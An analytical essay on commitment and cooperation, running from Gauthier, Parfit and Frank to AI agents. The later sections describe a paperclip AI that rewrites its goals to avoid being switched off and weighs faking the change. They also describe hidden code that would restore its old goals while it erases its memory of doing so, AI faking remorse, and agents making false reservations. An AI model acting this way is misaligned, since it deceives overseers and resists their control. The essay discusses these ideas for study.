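Gauthier made a similar argument in *Morals by Agreement*, though he asked people to become reliable rather than loving. A "straightforward maximiser" does whatever serves it best at each moment. A "constrained maximiser" cooperates with anyone it expects to cooperate in return, even when it could gain by defecting, and defects against everyone else. The constrained maximiser does better than the straightforward one only if others can recognise it.

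Suppose half of a population is of each type, and they play the Prisoner's Dilemma once with a random partner. Two constrained maximisers recognise each other 80% of the time and otherwise defect. A straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one 20% of the time. The constrained maximisers then average

0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.3,

while the straightforward ones average

0.5 × 1.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.2.

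Constrained agents do better than straightforward maximisers. But if maximisers can fool them 30% of the time, constrained agents average 1.25 and maximisers 1.3. In general, if a share *k* of the population is constrained, the chance of mutual recognition has to be at least (1 + *k*)/*k* times the chance of being fooled for constrained agents to do better. This ratio is three when *k* is one half and eleven when *k* is one tenth, so the disposition has trouble spreading while it is rare.

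Many philosophers object that a disposition can be rational to have even though the acts it leads to are not. Derek Parfit imagined a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man swallows a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but what he does under its influence is not. Similarly, these philosophers argue, it is irrational for a constrained maximiser to cooperate once their partner has cooperated, because they would gain 1 by defecting. Gauthier replied that an act is rational if it expresses a disposition that it is rational to have.

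Whether the agent can still change its mind matters more to its partner than whether it cares. A self-interested agent that can change its mind will defect as soon as its partner has committed, and a partner who can read its intentions will foresee this. An agent that is unable to change its mind works like the programs that cooperate after reading each other's code. It keeps fair bargains but need not care about anyone, which is why Gauthier's theory leaves out those who have nothing to bargain with.

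### Emotions as commitments

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions make it hard for people to change their minds. Someone who would feel terrible after cheating has a reason to be honest even when nobody is watching. Someone who becomes enraged when cheated will take revenge even when doing so leaves them worse off, which deters others from cheating them. These feelings are useful because people cannot switch them off at will. They are also hard to fake, since few people can blush on purpose.

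Frank tested this with Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan. Strangers talked in groups of three for up to half an hour, then predicted how each of the other two would play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Participants defected about a quarter of the time overall, but those expected to defect did so more than half the time. Some participants had been able to exchange promises, so the predictions may not have rested on signs of emotion alone.

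Frank did not expect honest people to drive out all the cheats. Suppose an honest person gets 2 with an honest partner and 0 with a cheat. Inspecting potential partners lowers the payoff by 0.25 but always allows an honest person to find another honest one, so someone who inspects gets 1.75. Trusting the first person they meet gives a higher average payoff once more than seven eighths of people are honest. Beyond that point nobody inspects, and cheats do well again.

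Science News' *Can AI 'feel' guilt?* describes a computer simulation by Theodor Cimpeanu and colleagues in which 900 simple agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents used six strategies, which differed in how readily an agent defected, felt guilt and responded to guilt. Under one strategy, an agent that defected gave up points until it cooperated again, but only if it learned that its partner also gave up points for defecting. This condition kept remorseless partners from taking advantage of it. In many versions of the simulation, especially when guilt took away few points and agents met only their neighbours, this strategy came to dominate and most agents cooperated.

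The agents in this simulation could drop guilt more easily than people can. They tended to copy neighbours with higher scores, so guilt spread only where it led to higher scores. The simulation did not cover how guilt might first arise. The philosopher Sarita Rosenstock, who was not involved, told Science News that a present-day chatbot can apologise while giving up almost nothing, and that a misaligned AI might pretend to feel remorse and then repeat the offence.

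### An AI that rewrites its own goals

An AI might be able to choose its own desires, which Hume only imagined. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) describe an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Its programmers fear it and may switch it off. Promising to look after them would not help, because they can foresee that it would break the promise once it no longer feared them. So it rewrites its goals to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips.

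The AI changes its goals in order to make more paperclips. Suppose it could make 1,000 tonnes if people left it running. If it keeps its original goal, there is a 90% chance that they will switch it off, so it can expect 100 tonnes. If it adopts the new goals and uses half its resources for people, it can expect 500. Pretending to change would bring it 1,000 tonnes if the trick worked and none if people saw through it, so it prefers to pretend unless they have at least an even chance of catching it. In the story, the AI judges that the risk of being caught is too high.

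Concern that an agent acquires for selfish reasons can outlast those reasons. Once an AI has come to care about people, it really values their wishes, so it has no desire to change back when it later becomes strong enough to ignore them. This is a better safeguard than a promise from an AI that still has its old goals.

People would still have to make sure that the change was genuine and permanent. Miller and colleagues suggest that the AI might hide a program that later restores its old goals, and might even erase its memory of doing so. In the story, the altered AI searches itself for such a program because it now fears turning back into a paperclip maximiser. Others who suspect a hidden program will trust the AI less, so it gains less by changing. Reputation is also a weaker safeguard against an AI that can rewrite its goals, since it could break a promise and then win back trust by visibly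 rewriting itself.

The AI would not necessarily make itself kind. It might make itself vengeful to deter attacks, or unwilling to accept less than 80% of any shared prize. In the story, it extends its concern to all of humanity because outsiders could also switch it off. It would have no such reason to care about people who posed no threat and had nothing to offer. Miller and colleagues accept that an AI that quickly became the most powerful agent around would probably not change its goals. So people could hope for this kind of change only while the AI still had something to fear or gain from them.

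Later bargains could also undo the change. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance and agree to value both products equally. They then meet a more powerful AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. Both may accept, because under their shared goals the extra thumbtacks could be worth more than the lost paperclips. The first AI would then hate the paperclips it originally wanted to make. It could have prevented this by refusing any future change that harmed its original goal, but its allies would have trusted it less. Human welfare could disappear from an AI's goals in the same way.

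### Good motives are not always enough

Even an AI that cares about people might cooperate badly with them. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that developers mostly train AI systems as if the world were fixed. The systems learn from existing text, and from reward models and tests that do not change in response to them. But once a system is in use, people, institutions and other AIs adapt to it, and what it learned may no longer apply.

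Trivedi and colleagues imagine three competing AI systems that book restaurant tables. Each learns to make false reservations to secure places for its own users, and the restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables. An AI that cared about every diner would not want to make false reservations, but it could still do harm if it misjudged how the restaurants and the other systems would react.

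Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean the process by which many parties settle on a good equilibrium and avoid bad ones, so their argument is not about whether an AI would be kind. The problem they address resembles the stag hunt, where two parties who care about each other may still defect because each expects the other to.

A superintelligence might learn to predict how others will adapt. Trivedi and colleagues reply that its arrival would create unprecedented situations, and that people may change their behaviour once they know a system is predicting it. They add that people may reject even a correct decision if they had no say in it. But historical records contain many examples of people adapting to new technology, and a capable system might learn more from them than Trivedi and colleagues allow. A dominant AI also might not need people to accept its decisions.

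One proposal is to train and test AI systems among partners that adapt. This could teach a system how its actions affect its partners and which arrangements they will accept. But if the system has no concern for others, the same training could also teach it when it can safely exploit them.
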